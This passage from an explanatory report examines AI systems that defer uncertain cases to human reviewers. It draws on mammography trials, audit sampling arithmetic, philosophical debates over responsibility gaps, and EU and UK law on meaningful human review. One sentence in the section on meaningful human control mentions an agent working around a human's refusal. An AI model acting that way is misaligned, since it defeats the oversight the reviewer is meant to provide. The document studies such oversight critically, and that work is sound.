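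A simpler rule, always taking the more confident partner's answer, looks easier to transfer to AI. *Does interaction matter?* cites a study in which this rule could beat both partners without any discussion. Hemmer and colleagues used much the same rule with an AI, except that the software estimated each person's confidence instead of asking for it.

### Simulations of breast screening

Some of the best evidence on these arrangements outside the laboratory comes from breast screening. Many European programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram independently. Nearly all mammograms are normal, so an AI that could safely read the clearly normal ones would save radiologists a great deal of work.

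Much of this evidence comes from simulations that replay old decisions. Researchers take past mammograms and the radiologists' recorded readings, run the AI on the images, and calculate what would have happened if the AI had decided some of the cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) did this with CoDoC, a system that learns when to use a diagnostic AI's output and when to leave a case to clinicians. Compared with double reading in a British programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives, missed no more cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped to develop CoDoC, described the settings as "hypothetical".

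*AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (Verboom et al., 2025) simulated a rule closer to the threshold rules described earlier. The AI estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. When it was confident, a low score led to a normal result and a high score to a recall for further tests, while two radiologists read all the other mammograms (Healthcare in Europe). The simulation used 41,469 Dutch mammograms from 2003 to 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*.

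With the best measure of uncertainty, the system would have found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, similar to double reading. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists would still have read 61.9% of the mammograms, and that the AI was more accurate when it was certain. AJMC's *AI assisted mammogram readings reduce radiologist workload maintain performance* quotes the researchers as saying that the method can work even with an AI that is worse than a single radiologist. This is possible because the AI only has to be good on the cases it decides itself.

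### What a replay leaves out

Replays take few resources and can cover very large numbers of cases. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* used 306,839 mammograms and estimated that two ways of using AI would reduce the reading by about 40% with almost no change in the number of cancers found. But replays rely on the assumption that radiologists would give the same readings today, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

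The old readings come from radiologists who saw every mammogram and received no message from an AI. A radiologist who received only the uncertain ones would see a higher proportion of cancers and ambiguous shadows, and would know that the AI had been uncertain about each scan. That might make them more alert, or more inclined to recall patients. As the thousand-scan example showed, a drop in accuracy on flagged cases can cancel the whole benefit of deferral, and a replay couldn't detect that drop.

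Radiologists seem to read mammograms differently once an AI has sorted them. In a German study of routine screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. Some of this difference is probably because the images tagged as normal were easier to read. But if the tag also made radiologists look less closely, their accuracy without it would be a poor guide to their accuracy with it.

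Replays can also exaggerate the time saved, because the examinations that still need reading take longer. The AI in the German study tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and these took 39 seconds to read on average, compared with 67 for the rest. Leaving them unread would remove more than half of the examinations but only about 43% of the reading time. Verboom and colleagues likewise say that further research, ideally a trial, is needed to find out how much time their method would save.

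Finally, gaps in old records can make an AI look worse than it is. If the AI would have recalled a woman whom the radiologists sent home, nobody performed the biopsy that might have proved it right. Unless she was diagnosed later, her case will count as a false alarm in the replay.

### Trials of AI triage

The largest completed trial is Sweden's MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI scored each mammogram in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

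Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after the screening found nothing. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The plausible range for the difference runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, though the AusDoc headline presents it as a 12% cut. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance.

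Screening with AI also detected a larger share of cancers (80.5%, compared with 73.8%), and both groups had the same rate of correct all-clears. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading. These results don't test deferral, because a radiologist read every mammogram. The AI determined how much human attention each one received and never gave an all-clear alone.

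A Spanish study called AITIC tested whether software could clear mammograms without a radiologist. It compared double reading with a strategy in which radiologists didn't read low-risk examinations, and included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The study planned for people to read only examinations with a score above 7, according to CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*.

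Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. However, recalls rose by 14.8%, which failed the study's test for being no worse than double reading. Both increases came from ordinary digital mammograms, and neither detection nor recalls changed much with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of imaging. If the reported 1.3% rise in recalls on digital mammograms means percentage points, there were about eight extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. Many women might accept the extra recalls in exchange for the extra detection.

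Simulations had suggested that recalls would be less of a problem. The German researchers calculated that leaving the "normal" examinations unread would have lowered recalls by 15%. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis from January 2026, found that triage reduced recalls by 11% across its studies and left detection unchanged. Detection held steady largely because each study had set its threshold to keep the programme's past sensitivity. The Spanish and German programmes differ in many ways, so the contrast between them isn't a clean test of simulation against reality, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a simulated benefit will appear in practice.

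Some studies report both measured and modelled results, which makes their headline figures easy to misread. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a UK study, tested an extra AI-prompted read in practice. The extra read found more cancers but increased workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The researchers only modelled the triage arrangement that would have reduced workload by 44%, and it would have missed one cancer that routine screening found.

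Both MASAI and AITIC compared AI-supported screening with two radiologists, not with the AI alone, so they don't establish complementarity. They do show that a health service can do as well as double reading, or better in some respects, with much less work, which may be all it needs to know. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing AI in place of the second reader.

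### Auditing the unflagged cases

A trial shows how a system performed while the trial lasted. Afterwards, the office has to keep checking the cases that no person sees, which means taking a random sample and having someone work out the right answers. The size of the sample depends on what the office wants to learn. If the AI is wrong on 3% of unflagged cases, the chance that 100 random cases include at least one error is

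$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$$

That is enough to show that errors occur, but not how often. An audit that found 3 errors in 100 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.6% and 8.5%, and one that found none would only suggest that the rate was below about 3%. To estimate a rate of 3% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the office needs

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.03 \times 0.97}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}100$$

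An office that audits 25 cases a week would reach this number in less than a year, provided that neither the AI nor the mix of cases changed much. Detecting rarer errors requires far larger samples. At MASAI's rate of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a sample would need about 1,900 women to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

The auditor can also be wrong. In the thousand-scan example, the AI was wrong on 3% of unflagged scans and the reviewer would have been wrong on 8%. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 10.5% of those scans, more than three times the AI's true error rate. So the office shouldn't count every disagreement as an AI error. A second expert or a later test result has to settle each one. The auditor and any second expert should answer before seeing the AI's answer, because anchoring could otherwise hide the errors the audit is meant to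 find.

Focusing an audit on unflagged cases just above the threshold, where errors are most common, finds more errors per hour but overstates the error rate unless the office corrects for it. Suppose that 300 unflagged scans have scores near the threshold and 7% of them are wrong, while another 600 score much higher and 1% are wrong. Auditing 100 from each group would find about 8 errors in 200, or 4%. Weighting each group by its real size gives the correct figure of 3%. The high-scoring group still needs auditing because an overconfident AI's worst mistakes will have high scores.

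### Conditions for better joint decisions

The evidence supports five conditions, though not equally strongly.

| Condition | Support |
|---|---|
| The reviewer is better than the AI on flagged cases, and the AI is better on the rest | Follows from the arithmetic, and Hemmer and colleagues showed that it is achievable |
| The AI's doubt separates its wrong answers from its right ones | Simulations, including the one by Verboom and colleagues |
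| The reviewer and the AI tend to make different mistakes | The model of shared confidence and the wildlife experiment |
| A weaker reviewer doesn't have to judge when to overrule a stronger AI | Both meta-analyses, though they mostly cover advice and can't establish the cause |
| Reviewers stay accurate when they see only flagged cases | Experiments show that accuracy can fall, so each office has to test this with its own reviewers |

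Neither explanations nor confidence figures had a significant effect on complementarity in the 2024 meta-analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this is an easier test than complementarity because people can make such gains simply by following a stronger AI more often.

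## Deciding who answers for the decision

An office can meet all five conditions and still make mistakes. In the thousand-scan example, the AI and the reviewer got 52 scans wrong between them, 27 that no person looked at and 25 that the reviewer decided. Someone has to explain those mistakes to the patients, and someone may deserve blame for them. It is much easier to agree on who these people are before a mistake happens, when nobody knows whose it will be.

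Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone can be to blame for what an AI system does. Most of them wrote about weapons, cars or machines in general, and few considered a system that asks for help, so their arguments need some adapting.

### How nobody could be to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary machines. Instructions tell an operator how a machine will behave, and so give the operator control over it. If someone uses a candle normally and burns the house down, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles aren't supposed to explode. Matthias argues that this scheme breaks down for machines that go on learning in use:

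1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
4. Society can't do without such machines.
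5. So society faces a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted this delay.

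The second premise doesn't fit many deferral systems. A classifier that a hospital tests and then leaves unchanged gives the same answer to the same scan every time. Its developer still can't tell in advance which scans it will get wrong. Matthias thinks statistics don't help with this, because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that doesn't rule out a mistake. Requiring certainty seems too strict. It would count against every deferral threshold, since calibration offers only an error rate. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills 3% of patients is responsible for deciding to offer it, even though she can't say which patients will die.

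Matthias also considers having an expert verify every diagnosis made by a system that looks for lung cancer cells. He dismisses the idea because the system is meant for places without an expert, and if every machine came with one, nobody would need the machine. He overlooks deferral, in which the system refers only the cases it is unsure about. A rural clinic that couldn't send 1,000 samples to a distant pathologist might manage to send 65. His objection is stronger when a machine works too fast for anyone to supervise it, because a request for review would come too late.

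In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) bases a moral objection on a similar gap. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asks whom we should try for the war crime.

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon unless someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't, because they could neither predict nor control what a truly autonomous weapon would choose to do.
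3. The commander can't either, because the weapon chose its own target.
4. Nor can the weapon, because punishment involves suffering and we can't make a machine suffer in a way that matters morally.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders don't control but are too young to be responsible for them.

His third premise depends on the weapon really making a choice. If the weapon is merely unpredictable, Sparrow accepts that the officer who deploys it may be responsible, as with artillery shells that land off target. A benefits classifier is much more like a shell than a child soldier, so by Sparrow's reasoning the office that deploys it can be responsible for its mistakes.

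Sparrow thinks human approval would solve the problem for a while, until faster combat and vulnerable communication links pushed armies to drop it. But a version of the problem remains even when a person has the last word, if that person relies on what the AI displays. A fighter pilot may decide whether to fire but see only icons that software has labelled as friend or enemy. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary of a file is in much the same position.

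### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are at least four gaps and that Matthias and Sparrow focus on only one. They also point out that a gap can arise without machines that learn. A large organisation can create one when many people each contribute a little to a harm, which philosophers call the *problem of many hands*. The last column of the table applies the four-gap scheme to review requests.

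| Gap | Example | What a request can change |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody deserves blame for an avoidable harm | A self-driving car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented | One person learns of the doubt and gets a choice, but only in flagged cases |
| Moral accountability: people can't explain their decisions to each other | A doctor can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | The doctor has to find her own reasons, unless she simply accepts the AI's guess |
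| Public accountability: public bodies can't explain their decisions to the public | A contractor can't or won't say why its benefits software failed | An officer decides the claim and can explain it |
| Active responsibility: people don't see, or can't fulfil, their duty to prevent harm | A manager sincerely believes that the harm her product does isn't her concern | The reviewer learns that a case needs care, but engineers may then leave the care to the reviewer |

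Culpability means blameworthiness, and both kinds of accountability are forms of answerability. Active responsibility is different because it concerns what people should do before anything goes wrong.

Benefits officers once met claimants and had considerable discretion over their claims. As agencies automated, much of that discretion moved to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees, and this opened a gap in public accountability. When an AI requests human review, an officer regains some of that discretion. But the software team still decides which claims reach the officer, and it may be unable to explain to a claimant why their claim wasn't sent for review.

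### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the premise that commanders lack control over whether autonomous weapons do harm, and argues that people can be responsible because they are in command. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2017), argue that our everyday ideas of responsibility are robust enough for new technology. Tigard reaches a similar conclusion in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible. Himmelreich's argument is the easiest to apply to an office, where a manager who can change the threshold or switch the system off is in command of it even if she never sees a claim.

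Others, including Königs in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), doubt that a gap would be much of a problem. Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. On their view, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe it, society can accept such failures with nobody to blame if it keeps the risk as low as technology allows, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they object that this standard would let engineers decide what counts as safe enough. They note that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying solely on doctors' opinions of what was reasonable. A confidence threshold raises the same worry because it determines how many people will suffer an error that nobody sees, even though it looks like a technical setting.

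Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option involves a serious moral loss, and whoever chooses has to live with having caused it. If two patients need the same kidney, letting software choose could spare a doctor years of guilt.

Deferral could undo this benefit by handing the most painful choices back to a person. Danaher's argument is therefore a reason for an office to defer less on tragic choices, whereas the earlier argument about contested values was a reason to defer more. How much to defer depends largely on whether the person who loses out is owed a human who will answer for the choice. A claimant who resigned to care for a parent does seem to be owed one, since an officer can give reasons and the claimant can dispute them. When two patients have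 equally good claims to a kidney, there may be no reason to give for choosing one over the other, and a lottery or software could be kinder without being less fair.

In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) think the two sides often talk past each other because they disagree, without saying so, about whether being responsible is more basic than holding people responsible. If holding people responsible is more basic, an office that publicly agrees in advance who will answer for its system helps to make that person responsible. Otherwise, the agreement is only as good as the knowledge and control the person really has.

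### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harm from AI usually leaves too many responsible people, not too few. He is concerned with answerability rather than blame. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. If the driver told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him, he would be treating them with contempt. He owes them an account of what happened, however short, and an assurance that he was taking care.

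An AI system's mistake puts many people in that driver's position, including engineers, testers, interface designers, managers and users. Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, argues that one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others are responsible too. In one of his examples, a car crashes after its software mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather and speeds up, and the owner's fuel-saving tyres can't grip the wet road. Neither the software's error nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but the engineer and the owner are each answerable for all of it. Likewise, an officer's approval of a wrong benefits decision doesn't make the vendor less answerable for it.

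Kiener does require that a person actually contributed to the outcome. If an engineer's backup system would have failed, but something else caused the crash first, the engineer isn't answerable for that crash. So if a reviewer never saw a claim because the AI didn't flag it, the reviewer isn't answerable for it, even if they would have made the same mistake.

In practice, victims can't question everyone who is answerable, and picking a few at random would be unfair. Kiener suggests that someone could volunteer, because it is fair to demand answers from a person who has agreed to give them. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a military version, in which a person of high standing writes a "blank check" by accepting responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

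Volunteering to take responsibility suits a hospital's chief executive better than its reviewers. A claims officer who has to tick "I accept responsibility" before the next claim will open hasn't meaningfully volunteered. Accepting responsibility also doesn't give anyone more control, whether they tick a box or accept it in advance for whatever happens. People who think blame requires control will therefore say that volunteers become answerable, or perhaps liable, but not blameworthy. Kiener thinks answerability may be enough, because people's explanations may reveal that someone was at fault, and that person can then be blamed.

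An organisation could also answer for a decision as a body. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups. The Paris appeals court treated Air France and Airbus as capable of guilt when it convicted them. But a company can't explain a decision to a claimant in person, so it still needs to name someone who will.

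### Does a request close the gap?

It is tempting to think that a review request settles all this. The argument would run as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a bad decision if they had control over it and knew, or should have known, what was at stake.
2. A flag lets the reviewer know that the case is doubtful.
3. It also gives the reviewer the decision.
4. So if the reviewer decides badly, someone meets both conditions for blame and there is no gap.

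The second premise has some support in medical ethics. Grote's *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know* (2021) is about how doctors can tell when to trust an AI system's output. A system that signals its uncertainty gives them at least a partial answer.

But a warning doesn't make anyone better at deciding. In the earlier example, the reviewer was right on 54% of one set of 50 flagged scans. Even a careful reviewer would make 23 errors on those scans after a clear warning, and it would be unfair to blame them. A defender of the argument could reply that the reviewer might have consulted a colleague, ordered another scan or recorded that the images were inconclusive. This is a good reply if those options were really available. Faas and colleagues warn designers against *pseudo-choices*, which give an overseer options but no meaningful way to affect the outcome. In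 their drone experiment, people could always reject every action, but this couldn't resolve the situation, and they did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. So the third premise holds only if the reviewer has a better option and a fair chance of finding it, as well as the final say.

The argument also covers only flagged cases. Nobody received a warning or a choice about the 27 scans that the AI got wrong on its own. The office may have had excellent reasons to trust the AI with them, but those reasons would only support saying that nobody was at fault. There would still be no one to blame, so the AI's requests for review don't narrow the responsibility gap in these cases.

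If anyone is to blame for the unflagged errors, it is probably someone who made a much earlier decision. Suppose an office lowers its threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, and 2,000 claims a year score between those figures, with an average of 0.925. If the AI is well calibrated, about 150 of those claims will get a wrong decision that no officer sees. The manager who approved the change can't know which claimants will be affected, but she knows roughly how many. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar point about a manager who puts a car on public roads while knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. The unpredictability doesn't excuse her, because she knew about it when she put the car on the road.

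Every threshold lets some errors through, so choosing one isn't in itself wrong. A manager who honestly weighed the errors against the cost of more reviews may deserve no blame, but she is still answerable for the choice and should be able to explain it to a claimant who got a wrong decision. If she chose a threshold of 0.90 to save on overtime and never looked at the error rate, she also deserves blame. In either case, she was responsible before any request reached a reviewer.

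### Flagging to shift blame

Another objection is that requests for human review can protect the people who send them. Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

In 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who had been in a position to intervene. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think blaming only the operator is too simple. Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona's authorities had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. They would assign some of the blame to Uber and the authorities, and would expect both to explain their choices to the victim's relatives.

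Too many review requests could create a moral crumple zone. Suppose the vendor in the thousand-scan example raises the threshold so that the AI flags 600 scans instead of 100. The AI is wrong on only 1% of the 400 it doesn't flag. The hospital still allows five hours for review, so the reviewer rushes and accepts the AI's guess on every flagged scan.

| | 100 scans flagged | 600 scans flagged |
|---|---|---|
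| Time for each review | 3 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Errors on unflagged scans | 27 | 4 |
| Errors on flagged scans | 25 | 63 |
| Total errors | 52 | 67 |

Total errors rise to 67, the same as if the AI had decided every scan alone. Yet the vendor can now advertise a 1% error rate on the scans its system decides, down from 3%, while the hospital's records show 63 human errors, up from 25.

Heavy flagging can come from a cautious vendor or a model that underestimates its own accuracy, so it doesn't prove bad faith. Vendors have an obvious incentive to shift blame by adjusting thresholds, but this is a risk rather than an established practice, since Elish's cases concern operators such as pilots. The vendor's motive affects how much blame it deserves, but the reviewer has 30 seconds either way. A hospital can detect the problem without knowing the motive by checking whether reviewers improve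 on the AI's guesses. The reviewer reduced 40 errors to 25 when there were 100 flags but prevented none when there were 600, so the reviews of those 600 only changed who was named as responsible for the errors.

Responsibility can also shift in the opposite direction. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of earlier research, describes *moral outsourcing*, in which people under stress leave ethical responsibility to a system that seems objective. If a vendor relies on reviewers to catch mistakes while the reviewers rely on the vendor's system, each has an excuse to take less care.

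### The AI as a second opinion

One way to keep a person responsible for each decision is to have them decide first and consult the AI afterwards. Kempt and Nagel propose this for medical diagnosis in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022). The AI gives a second opinion on the doctor's judgement, and if the two disagree, another doctor gives a third. Kempt and Nagel call this the *rule of disagreement*.

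Here, a case goes to human review when the AI and the doctor disagree, rather than when the AI is uncertain. This could catch mistakes that a confidence threshold misses, because the doctor may disagree when the AI is confident but wrong. A doctor has also judged every case and can answer for it.

Suppose that in the thousand-scan example every scan has two possible answers, the doctors and the AI make their errors independently, and the second doctor is as accurate as the first. The first doctor and the AI would disagree on about 140 scans, and the second doctor would get about 19 of those wrong. The first doctor and the AI would also agree on a wrong answer for about 12 scans. That makes 31 errors, compared with 52 under deferral, but doctors would read scans about 1,140 times instead of 100. The actual number of errors would also be higher than 31, since people and AI tend to find the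 same cases hard.

The rule only works if the first doctor commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. Otherwise the doctor will disagree with the AI less often because of anchoring, and perhaps also to avoid having to find a colleague. The rule best suits work where two people already check each case and the AI could replace one of them. It would do little to reduce a benefits office's backlog, because an officer would still have to decide every claim.

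### Meaningful human control

Debates about autonomous weapons also produced the idea of *meaningful human control*, which is supposed to be more than the ability to press a button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out an influential philosophical account of it in 2018, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply that account to their four gaps. Its two conditions both apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and rules.

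*Tracking* requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. *Tracing* requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and can't do, recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour, and is capable of taking on that responsibility.

Tracking affects which cases a system should flag. If officials disagree about whether caring for a parent is a good enough reason to resign, a claim that depends on this should go to an officer even if the AI is confident. A rule based on confidence alone would fail to flag the claim whenever a large majority of past decisions went the same way. Tracking also requires that the officer's answer has some effect, so an agent that works around a refusal can fail this condition.

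Tracing affects who receives the request. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a company whose managers have the technical ability to prevent accidents but not the motivation, while its drivers have the motivation but not the skill. Nobody has both, so it would be unfair to blame any of them. An office has the same problem if its engineers understand the threshold but never think about claimants, and its officers care about claimants but don't know what the threshold does. Teaching officers about the system's typical mistakes would help more than adding another line of explanation to the screen. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainable AI isn't enough to close the gaps and isn't always necessary, since people can be responsible for knowingly using a system they can't explain.

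Neither condition requires a person to decide every case. They say even an unsupervised self-driving car could satisfy both on a dedicated lane with signs it can read and fairly predictable traffic. A system that handles routine, unflagged claims could also satisfy both if a named manager understood it and accepted responsibility for its decisions.

The account's weak point is the word "relevant". Uber wanted faster testing, Arizona wanted investment, and pedestrians wanted to cross the road safely. A system can't follow all of these reasons when they conflict, and the tracking condition gives no rule for whose should take priority. An office that wants to use the condition has to decide that first.

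### Dividing the duties in advance

These arguments support dividing duties among the developer, the organisation that deploys the system and the reviewer. Blame still depends on what each of them did, but it is much easier to judge when they all knew what they were supposed to do.

| Who | Duties before and during use | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Measure and disclose the error rate on unflagged cases and the system's known limits; show reviewers the underlying facts; agree any change in the number of flags with the organisation | How the system scores cases and what its requests contain |
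| Deploying organisation | Choose the threshold and record why; give reviewers enough time, training and authority; audit unflagged cases; name a senior person who agrees to answer for them | The threshold, the reviewers' working conditions and every unflagged decision |
| Reviewer | Judge flagged cases on their merits and give reasons; say when the evidence doesn't settle a case; report requests that can't be answered properly | Their own judgement on flagged cases, if they had the means to decide |

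The organisation has the longest list because it has the most control over the arrangement. It can change the threshold, hire more reviewers or stop using the system, and a reviewer can do none of these. The developer's duty to disclose matters because the organisation can't make an informed choice of threshold without knowing the error rate. Sparrow makes the related point that if a weapon's manufacturer has been open about a limitation, responsibility for it passes to whoever deploys the weapon anyway.

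The condition on the reviewer's responsibility is meant to prevent a moral crumple zone. If a reviewer who has 30 seconds for each case makes a mistake, people should first ask the organisation about the time limit. The condition doesn't excuse a reviewer who had an hour and didn't open the file.

Several of the philosophers would reject parts of this division. Matthias would say that if the system keeps learning, the developer and the organisation can't foresee its mistakes, so it is unjust to hold them responsible. The division avoids some of that injustice by making them answer for deploying and supervising the system, not for failing to predict each error. But anyone who thinks someone must be to blame for each error will find this evasive.

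Danaher could object to naming someone to answer for every unflagged decision, since that would bring back the burden that software might have lifted from people who face tragic choices. A hospital could partly accommodate him by making the senior person answer for the allocation rule, but not for why one patient received a kidney and another didn't. Kiener could accept naming someone as long as that person really volunteered and nobody took the naming to excuse everyone else.

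The most fundamental disagreement would come from people who believe that some decisions should by right be made by a human. A named executive who answers for 900 unflagged sentencing decisions hasn't made any of them or heard any of the defendants.

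## Meeting the legal duties on human review

European law partly supports the view that some decisions belong to a human by right. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone. Other laws cover the design of AI systems, the criminal liability of someone sitting in a self-driving car, and compensation for injuries. Several of these do not apply yet.

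| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Has applied since May 2018 |
| Articles 22A–22D of the UK's version of the GDPR | Have applied since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024, rules on transition demands (UK) | Passed, but not yet in force |
| Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 (EU) | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |

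### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has given explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

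A deferral system makes many decisions of this kind. If an AI decides 935 of 1,000 benefit claims and passes 65 to an officer, the office needs an exception for all 935, even if the officer handles the other 65 carefully. For a public body, that exception is usually a law that authorises the automated decisions. Decisions based on health data must meet a stricter test, which requires either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A hospital that let software clear mammograms without a human reading them would probably have to meet that test if a court accepted that an all-clear significantly affects a patient.

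The leading case on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. It is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what data it held about her, it told her the score and broadly how scoring worked, but would not disclose the factors or their weights. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

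The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU agreed that treating the score as mere preparation risked letting companies circumvent Article 22. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court relied on the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they don't know about it.

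This is a problem for an office whose requests include the AI's guess. An officer formally decides each flagged claim, but the lenders in SCHUFA also made the formal decisions. If officers nearly always follow the guess, a court could treat the guess as the decision. Leaving it out of the request makes that much harder to argue, so an office has a legal reason to withhold the guess in addition to the reasons from the experiments.

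### When a person's involvement is real

In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human review of an automated decision must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

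An office can partly test its reviews by checking how often officers reject the AI's guess. High agreement proves little when the AI is nearly always right, but its guesses are much less accurate on flagged cases. If they are right in 60% of those cases, as in the thousand-scan example, and officers accept 97% of them, then officers are approving at least 37 wrong answers in every 100 flagged cases, which would be hard to call meaningful review.

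Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

The British and European tests are fairly close, but failing them has different consequences. In the EU, the office must stop unless an exception applies. In the UK, it can generally continue if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention, though stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. An officer who approves a flagged claim after forty seconds without opening the file would probably fail both tests, but a British office might be able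 to continue lawfully by acknowledging that the software had made the decision.

These rights also let the person affected request a review. A claimant can challenge a mistake that the AI made with high confidence and would never have flagged, provided they know that software made the decision and have the energy to contest it.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself. Most of its duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include those used in recruitment, credit assessment and decisions about public benefits. It distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it.

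Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires an AI to signal uncertainty. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected performance;
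- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

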